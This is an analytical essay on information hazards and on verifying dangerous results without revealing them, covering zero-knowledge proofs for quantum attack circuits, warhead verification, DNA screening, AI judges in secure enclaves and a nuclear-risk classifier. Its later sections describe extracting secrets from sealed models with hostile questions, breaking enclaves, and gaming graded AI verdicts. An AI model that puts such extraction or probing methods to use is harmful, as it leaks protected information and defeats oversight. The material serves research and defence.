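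Osterholm's letter shows how quickly a small group can leak. He dated it 12 April and shared it with the board and NIH staff. *Science* and *Nature* both had it the next day, according to MDedge's *controversy over h5n1 flu continues*, and he denied being the source. People probably guard a colleague's complaint less carefully than a dangerous method. Still, the letter mentioned a further result that Fouchier had disclosed at the closed meeting but that was not in his paper, so the leak made public the existence of a finding the board had not been asked to judge.

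### What a small group misses

Extra reviewers can also catch mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer misses one danger in five, independently of the others, and that any of them can stop the project. With one reviewer who never leaks, the assessment is worth 9.2, as in the earlier example. If he instead has a 4% chance of finding a danger and a 2% chance of then leaking it, this reduces the value by 0.04 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.8, to 8.4. Adding a second reviewer who is equally likely to leak raises the value to 15.1, because a danger now gets through only if both miss it. A third raises it to 15.7, but a fourth lowers it to 15.0, so the best panel has three members.

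That result depends on the reviewers overlooking different dangers. If all three trained in the same field and would overlook the same danger, the second and third add only the risk of a leak. A small panel from one field can therefore be worse than a single reader, though it looks more thorough.

A larger panel would have to include people from other fields, whom the organizers often trust least. Outsiders are also more likely to be disinterested, because specialists in a dangerous subject usually have careers in it, as the flu researchers who advised the board did. An agency can have interests too. The NSA may want to keep a paper secret because it would help other countries protect themselves against its codebreakers. The Smyth Report's reviewers had the opposite bias, because the general who oversaw them wanted to publish.

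Outsiders cannot easily correct any of this, because they have not seen what the panel saw. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from a centre at RAND, recommends that an independent body check researchers' ratings of their own work. It also cites a finding that officials have rarely consulted the American biosecurity board about difficult experiments, and that the board has given no such help since the bird flu dispute. There is therefore little record of how often such a board is right.

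### The most optimistic person decides

A panel's verdict also doesn't stop anyone else who has the idea and is free to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each publish the same discovery. They all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether publishing would do good. The unilateralist's curse is that if each acts on their own judgement, the discovery comes out if even one of them is in favour, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

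In their model, publication has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make a harmful release look beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people gets it wrong is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone would wrongly publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person wrongly publishes rises to about 50% with four people and about 96% with 18, even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless.

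Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's bomb project, which probably overstates his part, since Frisch and Peierls did their calculation independently. But that strengthens the point about numbers, because his silence could not have stopped them.

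Everyone who has the idea could compare notes, but telling the others may itself be the disclosure in dispute. A cautious person can instead allow for the others without contacting them. If they have probably had the same idea and kept quiet, his enthusiasm is more likely to be a mistake, and he should publish only if the benefit looks large. In one version of the model, he should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 if two people could publish, and at least 1 if four could. But he has to guess how many others there are, and if he wrongly thinks he is alone, he will make no allowance.

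A group can also agree to vote. This protects against the reverse problem too, in which any member can block publication and the most pessimistic person decides. If every member of the biosecurity board had held a veto, Fouchier's paper would have failed. But the board's vote was only advisory, and the authors and journals were free to ignore it.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, is an awkward case for their principle. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that people who acted alone have often done good, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. Their reply is that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier generations may have been too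 deferential for other reasons. For ideas that could kill many people, a better reply is that publication can't be undone. The biosecurity board could change its advice from withholding to publishing after three months, but it could not have withheld the work once it was published.

### How widely should biologists share?

Biosecurity experts disagree about whether their field is too secretive. *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 experts chosen by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, so they are not a representative sample. One worries about inspiring attackers and wants to disclose threats publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need to know. Another complains about colleagues who find an alarming paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it.

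Several others think that secrecy currently does more harm. One had trouble even defining the problem they were hired to solve, because nobody would describe it. Another says that a few people have gained a lot of influence by controlling sensitive information, and that where others can check their reasoning, they make too many mistakes to deserve that trust.

Part of the dispute is about attackers. An expert who favours openness argues that anyone able to exploit a theoretical vulnerability can already find it in the literature, and that anyone who needs to be told about it could not exploit it. Those who favour secrecy worry more about giving people the idea of trying. None of the 11 experts proposes to publish recipes. The two sides differ mostly over general descriptions of threats, which are idea hazards and attention hazards, but which funders and policymakers need in order to act on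 those threats.

Secrecy can also keep information from the people who are supposed to act on it. Companies that make DNA to order have to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. According to one of the experts, the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers harmful, so they may unknowingly fill an order for one of the others.

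## Can a dangerous result be verified without being revealed?

Cryptographers can prove certain facts about a secret without revealing it. With such a proof, a reviewer could confirm that a researcher has a dangerous result without becoming one more person who might leak it. In March 2026 a team led by Google tried this with an attack that needs fewer resources than earlier ones to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Another researcher published a similar attack two months later.

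### Proving without showing

Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that the colours differ. He takes a ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and holds them out again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour she would have to guess, and she would get 20 rounds in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

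This is a zero-knowledge proof, an idea that Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace to work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s. Such a proof has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the other person.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheat will almost certainly fail.
- Zero knowledge: the other person learns only that the statement is true.

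The third property holds for Anna and Ben because Ben always knew whether he had swapped the balls. He could have written down her correct answers himself, so he learned from them only that she could tell the balls apart.

But Ben did learn that the colours differ, and no proof of that fact could have helped Anna hide it. A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence but reveals the statement, so it protects against data hazards much better than idea hazards. If the statement is that someone has found a cheap way to attack something, the proof confirms that such an attack is feasible, which might otherwise have been only a rumour.

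### Google's hidden circuits

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to check that a payment comes from the owner of the money. A large enough quantum computer could forge payments with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. The size of the computer and the time the attack takes depend on the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer carries out. The number of logical qubits (quantum bits with error correction) determines the size, and the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, largely determines the time.

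In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two attacks, one needing at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. They estimated that the new circuits could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier figure. A machine that had done part of the work in advance could find a key about nine minutes after a payment appeared. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might have time to redirect the money.

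Nobody has a machine anywhere near that size. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the best devices in April 2026 as having hundreds of qubits.

The Google team had published its earlier attacks on RSA in full. This time it withheld the circuits after discussions with the American government, and Babbush and Neven urged other researchers to do the same in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026). The team worried that attackers could use a detailed design. Software companies can usually fix a flaw before a disclosure deadline, but replacing a currency's cryptography takes much longer, partly because its users have to agree on the change. The team therefore saw withholding the details for longer as consistent with coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

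Complete silence also seemed dangerous, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off preparing for it. An estimate without evidence could look like an attempt to frighten investors, since a currency's value depends on public confidence. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to let the team issue a credible warning while keeping the method secret.

Craig Gidney, a member of the team, describes the proof as a compromise in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He had found the improvement about a year earlier and planned to publish it as usual, but for the first time he met objections. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a suitable quantum computer within years, but put the chance above 10%, which he considered high enough to matter to anyone responsible for security.

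### What the proof covered

The team's proof covers only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. This step accounts for most of the work in Shor's algorithm, and the computer repeats it 28 times. The team proved that it had a circuit for this step with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Each repetition also needs about 200,000 gates to look up values in tables, so with the first circuit the whole attack takes 28 × 2.9 million gates, or about 81 million, which is within the announced limit of 90 million.

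To make the proof, the team wrote a program that takes a circuit as secret input and tests it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, explains the technique with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, readers can verify that someone ran the program correctly, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's program published a digital fingerprint of the circuit and limits on the circuit's size.

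The program ran each circuit on 9,024 inputs and accepted it only if every answer was right. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of all inputs would pass with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs is still accurate enough for an attacker, because the errors would spoil the attack at most 1% of the time. The team could not choose easy inputs, because the program calculated them from the circuit itself, so changing the circuit would also have changed the inputs.

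Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the statement revealed two features of their design, but other recent designs shared both. The size limits revealed more, because circuit designers now knew how small a circuit could be. Trail of Bits compared the limits with published methods and identified an obstacle that one well-known approach would have to overcome to meet them.

### A forged result

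On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which would have been a major advance. The company had found mistakes in Google's checking program and written an input that exploited them. The program failed to count nearly six million Toffoli gates and accepted steps that no quantum computer could carry out. Anyone who checked the proof with Google's original software would have accepted it as genuine.

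The flaw was in the checking program, not the cryptography. The forged proof correctly established that the program had accepted an input, but the program should have rejected it. Babbush and colleagues corrected the software in a revised version dated 15 April, without changing the circuits. Until then, their proof had been weaker evidence than it seemed. They also noted that the proof system relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge their proof too.

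Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. The company found the mistakes only because Google had published its checking program with good documentation. If Google had also kept the program secret, outsiders could not have discovered that its proofs could be forged.

### Two months of secrecy

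On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, France, published circuits comparable to Google's, along with their code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He declined to discuss Google's reasons for secrecy and followed the field's earlier practice of making results reproducible.

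Participants in a public contest inspired by Google's announcement improved the circuits further. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to lower a circuit's score, which is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July, the participants had cut the starting circuit's score by 86%, to less than half of Google's. Their best circuit solved a slightly easier problem, so the table gives a version adapted for the full attack.

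| Circuit for one point addition | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (withheld) | March | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (withheld) | March | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | April | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.39 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.86 million |
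| Long and colleagues, adapted | September | 1,162 | 1.68 million |

The groups did not count everything the same way, so small differences in the table mean little. But the open designs had clearly caught up. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) started from a published design for the whole attack that needed about 1,450 qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates. Google's withheld design with a similar number of qubits needed up to 70 million gates.

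### Was it the news or the earlier paper?

Like the Nth Country Experiment, this case is not a clean test of whether knowing that something is feasible helps others do it. The proof revealed that good circuits existed without showing how they worked, but members of the team had already published the key technique. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that in October 2025 they had described a way to multiply numbers with fewer qubits, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the part of adding points on a curve that takes the most resources. Gidney wrote that the team knew anyone could work out the circuits by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". Schrottenloher credits the main idea of his circuits to that work.

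The timing suggests that the announcement still helped. The technique had been public for about five months without anyone else publishing circuits this efficient, and then someone did within two months of the announcement. Unlike the searcher in the earlier model, researchers did not need to learn that a solution existed, because they already knew that Shor's algorithm worked. They learned how much more efficient it could be, which gave them a reason to look for a useful technique in the team's other papers.

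But this is only one case, and researchers were already active in this field. Schrottenloher had worked on an earlier attack that used very few qubits, so he was unusually well placed to find another. A separate group posted a new space-saving method only days after Google's announcement, too soon to have developed it in response.

Aaronson had doubted in April that the secrecy would help much, since other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew that one existed. A commenter on his post recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system without giving the details, and someone else worked them out within a week.

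### Why Gidney would now publish

Gidney gives three reasons why he would not have expected the secret to last even without the earlier paper. One is that secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought announcing a hidden solution could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest is good evidence for this. Justin Drake, who co-wrote Google's paper, also co-wrote the paper about the contest. However, publishing the circuits might have attracted as many people, and they would have started with a better design.

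His second reason is that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. He gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics, with no hint of the method, because he thought they were homework. The story illustrates how confidence can help, but not how often it does, because people don't retell stories about students who made the same mistake and failed.

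The third reason is that a proof hides the method but identifies people who know it, so criminals and governments can learn whom to threaten. Gidney thought this would make such an announcement foolish if quantum computers could already run the attack. A group could publish a proof anonymously, since its validity doesn't depend on who made it, but in a small field other people might guess who they were.

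He concluded, "We should just publish openly." This is persuasive for quantum circuits. The secret could protect users only if it lasted until they replaced their cryptography, which could take years, but it lasted two months. Schrottenloher's circuits gave defenders the same warning in a form they could inspect and run. Aaronson had compared the situation to the calculation that Frisch and Peierls kept secret in 1940, but cryptographers he respected told him that their field had decades of experience and "the answer is that you publish".

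No quantum computer could run Google's attack in 2026, so even a complete leak would not have put anyone's money at immediate risk. The case for openness is weaker if an attacker could use a discovery immediately, or if nobody has published its ingredients.

At least one other company, doubleAI, has kept a circuit secret in the same way. The newsletter Quantum Zeitgeist reports the company's claim that its AI system designed a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates. The company published a zero-knowledge proof but kept the circuit out of the contest, whose rules would have made it public. For a business, this partly answers Arrow's paradox, since customers can confirm that a secret works before they buy it. But the secret may soon lose its value, since Long and colleagues report an open circuit whose score was only about 5% worse.

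### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Zero-knowledge methods are more promising when the statement being proved reveals little. Under a disarmament treaty, a country might have to prove to inspectors that an object it plans to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead. The inspectors already know that the country has warheads, so confirming that this object is one would not help them build their own. But an ordinary X-ray or neutron image could reveal the design.

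Inspectors could use a machine that examines the warhead and displays only "yes" or "no", but the host country might rig it to approve fakes, and the inspectors might rig it to record secrets. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to verify a warhead without measuring anything secret.

One method of verifying nuclear warheads compares an object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe to be genuine. Neutrons pass through each object into an array of detectors, where they form bubbles that can be counted. More neutrons get through the thin parts than the thick ones, so the pattern of bubbles would normally reveal the design. To prevent this, the host country preloads the detectors with the reverse of the expected pattern. Suppose every detector would record 1,000 bubbles with no object in the way,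 but one should record only 300 behind a thick part of the warhead. The host gives that detector 700 bubbles beforehand. If the object matches, every detector ends up with about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank image.

Random variation must not reveal the pattern either. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in the detector every time, only the other 300 would vary at random, and inspectors who repeated the test could work out the split from the amount of variation. The number of bubbles from the first exposure therefore has to vary at random too, so that the total varies as it would with no object present.

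A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and another for a fake. To catch this, the inspectors choose at random which set to use with which object. With two objects, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 95% after five rounds. If a set doesn't match its object, the image is no longer blank and may reveal part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

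*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. The experiment compared one matching arrangement and four altered ones with a reference arrangement, repeating each measurement ten times. It could confirm a match without revealing the arrangement, and could detect significant differences. This supports the principle, but the experiment used only seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy, and a warhead is much more complicated than a row of cubes. The detectors contain no electronics, which avoids the kind of software mistake that undermined Google's proof.

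The comparison is reliable only if the reference warhead is genuine. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose a missile in service and have the host remove its warhead, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes another physical method, which checks an object's shape and composition without revealing either. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes prototype software for tracking warheads that would let countries prove they are complying with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data.

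### A list that nobody can read

Companies that make DNA to order face the opposite problem, since they can read the customer's sequence but may not see the full list of dangerous ones. Customers may also object to sending their sequences to an outside checker, because these can be trade secrets. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free service that compares the two without revealing either. It uses methods related to zero-knowledge proofs, roughly as follows:

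1. The company's software cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. It disguises the pieces and sends them to several key servers, which scramble them without being able to read them. Each server holds only part of the secret key, and a minimum number must cooperate, such as three out of five.
3. The company removes its disguise and sends the scrambled pieces to a database of dangerous sequences, which the key servers have scrambled in the same way.
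4. The database operator looks for matches and tells the company whether to accept or refuse the order.

If the scrambling formula were public, someone could scramble every known virus with it and see which ones were on the list. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces anyone can check. The protection fails if an attacker takes over enough servers at once, so the servers regularly change their parts of the key.

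Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million DNA letters from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It refused 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. This is good evidence that the system seldom stops harmless orders by mistake, but much weaker evidence of how many dangerous orders it would miss, because few if any of these customers were trying to evade it.

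If a customer orders part of an apparently harmless virus and the system refuses, the customer may still infer that someone considers the virus dangerous. This matters little for well-known pathogens, but it could create an attention hazard if the list contains a threat that nobody has made public. Limiting the number of checks makes such entries harder to find by trial and error, but a single refusal may be enough to confirm a correct suspicion.

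The system is designed so that no one needs to know the whole list. Scientists can add a new threat without showing it to the people who run the system, but they have to recognize the threat first. If they are wrong, secrecy may keep other experts from correcting them, as it did with botulinum toxin H. And if nobody has realized that a sequence is dangerous, the system will miss it unless it happens to resemble something on the list, and the company will fill the order.

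## Can a machine judge an idea and then forget it?

A zero-knowledge proof works only when somebody can state exactly what a computer should check. Nobody can do that for most ideas, so someone has to read the idea and think about it. Several research groups have proposed giving this job to an AI model in sealed hardware. The model would read the idea, report a verdict and then forget the idea completely, whereas a human reviewer can't forget it at will.

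### Buyers that forget

The proposal began as an answer to Arrow's paradox. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) simulated a market where language models bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. The buying model read each offered passage in full, decided whether it was worth the price, and forgot it if it wasn't. Buyers that could read passages before paying gave better answers than buyers that saw only titles and similar details.

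Making the model forget was easy, because a language model retains nothing of a text once its operator clears it from the input. But sellers in a real market would have to trust the operator to clear it.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, proposed relying on hardware instead, using a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that uses encryption to hide its contents, even from the computer's owner. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into the enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals everything. The enclave releases the invention and the payment if the agents agree on a price, and deletes the session if they don't.

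In the model, an invention is worth ω with the investor's help and a fraction α of that without it. Outside an enclave, the investor could take whatever he saw without paying, so the inventor shows him nothing. Inside an enclave, the agents split the gain from cooperating equally, which gives a price of ω(1 + α)/2. If the invention is worth 100 with help and 40 without, the investor pays 70 and keeps 30.

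Full disclosure requires agents that serve their owners faithfully and an invention that isn't too valuable to protect. To make theft harder, the scheme splits the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude. If each breach has a chance p of detection and C is the penalty, the most valuable secret that the scheme can protect is worth

Φ = kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

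With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 10 million, one provider can protect a secret worth up to 10 million, and three can protect one worth up to 210 million. If the invention is worth more than that, the inventor reveals only part of it. Stephenson and colleagues also show that the inventor and the investor both still gain if their agents make moderate mistakes, partly because the investor's agent has a fixed budget.

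The formula is less reassuring when the invention is a weapon. It compares a thief's profit with a fine, and a government that wants the weapon may not care about the fine. It also leaves out the harm to everyone else. And the buyer receives the invention if the deal succeeds, whereas nobody should receive it after a danger assessment.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to a judge. The parties agree beforehand on a model, its instructions, and the inputs and outputs they will allow. In one example, research groups submit their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using sealed hardware to judge public grant applications.

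### The steps, and whom to trust

An assessment of a dangerous idea could work like this:

1. The originator and the person who wants the verdict choose a model, a question and a list of permitted answers, such as "dangerous" and "not dangerous".
2. One of them starts an enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on, a check known as attestation.
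4. If the fingerprints match, the originator sends the idea through an encrypted connection.
5. The model reads the idea and answers. A separate program blocks any answer that isn't on the list.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key, so that nobody can read whatever is left.

The procedure avoids creating another reader, but the originator still has the idea. It works only if several people and things can be trusted.

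| Trusted party or part | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Keep its signing keys secret and build the chip as described |
| Host of the computer | Refrain from attacking it physically |
| Software | Contain no flaw that lets the idea out |
| Model | Judge correctly, without hinting at the idea |
| Originator | Submit the real idea, with nothing important left out |

Attestation can establish which software ran, and an enclave can certify which text it received, but neither shows that the text was complete.

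Parts of this procedure now work in practice. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute tested an enclave with two public stand-ins for their secrets, an old language model and five rows of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that computing took just over one minute of the 28-minute session, and that people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

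The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unpublished safety questions. Google could not see the questions or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Google also wanted to hide some of its code, which the evaluators could accept because the enclave limited the hidden parts to approved operations that cannot send data out. The model was being tested rather than acting as a judge, but a sealed judge would need the same machinery. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), suggests that the method will matter most for very sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity.

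*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat Intel's and AMD's enclaves with less than $1,000 worth of equipment and no help from the chip maker. Trask, Messing and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about current chips when they write that breaking an enclave's guarantees would take collusion between the host and the chip maker. On Intel machines, the attacker can also forge attestations, so the parties might send their secrets to a computer with no protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls the attack cheap and simple. Intel and AMD reply that enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix existing chips with an update.

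The choice of host therefore matters. If the originator hosts the enclave, the idea is as safe as before, but the originator could forge the verdict. If the evaluator hosts it, the evaluator could extract the idea. In the 2026 test, Google owned the model and its cloud division ran the computers, so the evaluators relied on Google not to tamper with its own machines. That is reasonable for a list of test questions, since Google would risk its reputation for very little. But a weapon design might attract an intelligence service that could get someone into the data centre.

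### What the answers give away

A sealed model can still reveal a secret in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put three small language models in an enclave, gave them private texts and asked questions designed to extract protected details. Without further defences, the models revealed these details in 49% to 100% of their answers to the most hostile questions. Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This reduced the average leakage to 5% or less in every test. They also made every answer take the same time to produce, because a slow answer can reveal that there was a lot to report.

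These figures may be too low. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to screen the answers and to look for paraphrased leaks afterwards, so it could have missed the same hints both times. The secrets were also easy to define because a program had marked names and similar details in advance, whereas nobody can list every way to paraphrase an idea.

A judge that can answer only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" can leak much less. But if people know roughly what the originator was working on, a verdict of "dangerous" is evidence that it is feasible. Stephenson and colleagues raise this objection against zero-knowledge proofs. Their own scheme releases nothing if there is no deal, but an assessment has to release its verdict, so the objection applies to assessments too.

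Further questions narrow down what the idea could be, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. But an evaluator has honest reasons to keep asking, because a few answers can leave out something important. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and finds after paying that it is an elephant, not a forklift. Similarly, an evaluator who asks only whether an idea could start a pandemic may miss that it could ruin a harvest. Fixing the questions in advance limits what the answers reveal, but it also prevents the evaluator from following up on a surprising answer.

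Attackers could also use the judge to improve their own ideas. With the earlier lock of 20 two-way switches, an attacker needs about half a million attempts on average if the judge reports only whether a setting opens the lock. If the judge gives a score that rises with each correct switch, 21 attempts are enough, one to get a starting score and one to test each switch. A more precise danger rating would therefore be more useful to both honest evaluators and attackers. The operator could limit the number of submissions, as the DNA screening system does, though an attacker might submit under several names.

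The safest person to receive the verdict is an honest originator, who already knows the idea. A machine that really could not leak would need no clearance, so the originator could avoid the evaluation regress by getting a second opinion from it before deciding whether to show the idea to anyone else. But this would not restrain an originator who intends to publish regardless of the verdict.

### What survives the erasure

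Shutting down the enclave erases the idea but not what the model learned in training. A model that can explain why a weapon design would fail may also be able to correct it. Anyone with a copy of the model could then ask it for a working design.

It is uncertain how often the ability to judge an idea comes with the ability to produce it. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a model might recognize a dangerous idea that it could never have produced. But a model can also be worse at checking than at producing. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now outdated model, to check whether colourings of a network obeyed a simple rule. It was right only 35% of the time and recognized just 14% of the correct colourings, but it was more often able to write a correct program to do the check. Current models would do far better, and a judge that could write and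 run such programs inside the enclave would be more reliable, though it would also be closer to doing the research itself.

Unlike the staff of a laboratory, a model sealed in an enclave could work out an attack on a cipher, report that the cipher is weak, and lose the attack when the enclave shuts down. But the attack would stay secret only until somebody gave a similar model the same task, and the report that the cipher is weak would be a good reason to do so. The method also works only for ideas that a computer can test, which rules out questions that need a physical measurement, such as how many neutrons uranium gives off.

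It is hard to decide whether to publish the judge's weights. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a full check of the software in an enclave practically requires a public model. But attackers could run a public model on their own computers and practise deceiving it with unlimited submissions. Keeping the weights secret prevents this. The originator can still verify that the model cannot send the idea anywhere, as the evaluators did with Google's hidden code, but cannot verify that its developer trained it to judge honestly.

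### Testing a judge in a sealed box

An enclave that hides the idea also hides the judge's mistakes. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) studied how much an inventor's agent reveals in a negotiation like the one Stephenson and colleagues designed. To save time and money, Bottazzi and Park ran the agents on ordinary computers and told the agents whether they were in an enclave. The researchers do not know how to repeat the study in a working enclave, because nobody outside could read the agents' replies to score them.

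They tested ten models on ten inventions and scored each reply from 0, for no disclosure, to 1, for full disclosure. The average was 0.30 when the agent believed it had no protection and 0.45 when its instructions merely claimed that it was in an enclave. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, with seven models revealing more and three revealing less. A failed attestation cut it to 0.09. The models sensibly held back when attestation failed, but many also trusted an unsupported claim. Ordinary software should therefore check the attestation and withhold the idea until it passes, instead of leaving the decision to a model.

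To find out whether a machine judges danger accurately, someone has to test it on ideas already known to be dangerous or safe. If the dangerous ideas are real, the testers learn them. Developers have tried several ways to avoid this.

#### Questions close to the hazard

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses substitute questions to measure whether a language model has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security cover subjects that lead up to the hazardous knowledge or lie close to it, and the team removed sensitive material before publication. The specialists who wrote the questions had to know which knowledge was hazardous in order to leave it out, but later users of the test did not.

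A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the basics is unlikely to know the rest. A high score is harder to interpret, because many harmless experts would also score well and the test leaves out the difficult final steps.

The research group EleutherAI also used three relatively benign biological agents as substitutes when it demonstrated how outsiders could search a company's private training data for dangerous biology. The company had to approve the search program before running it, so in a real audit, a program that searched for an unpublished threat might have revealed that threat to the company.

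#### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic needed to know whether its AI model Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but the people who could recognize dangerous answers were not allowed to explain them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top-secret environment.

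After a year of such tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it had written so they could be shared. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's release that August. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that Anthropic tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, generated from examples that the NNSA had supplied. The NNSA then confirmed which prompts the classifier had judged correctly. This process did not require the NNSA to hand over its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

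Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless, so few that a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could have produced no false alarms. In real use, where harmful conversations are very rare, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

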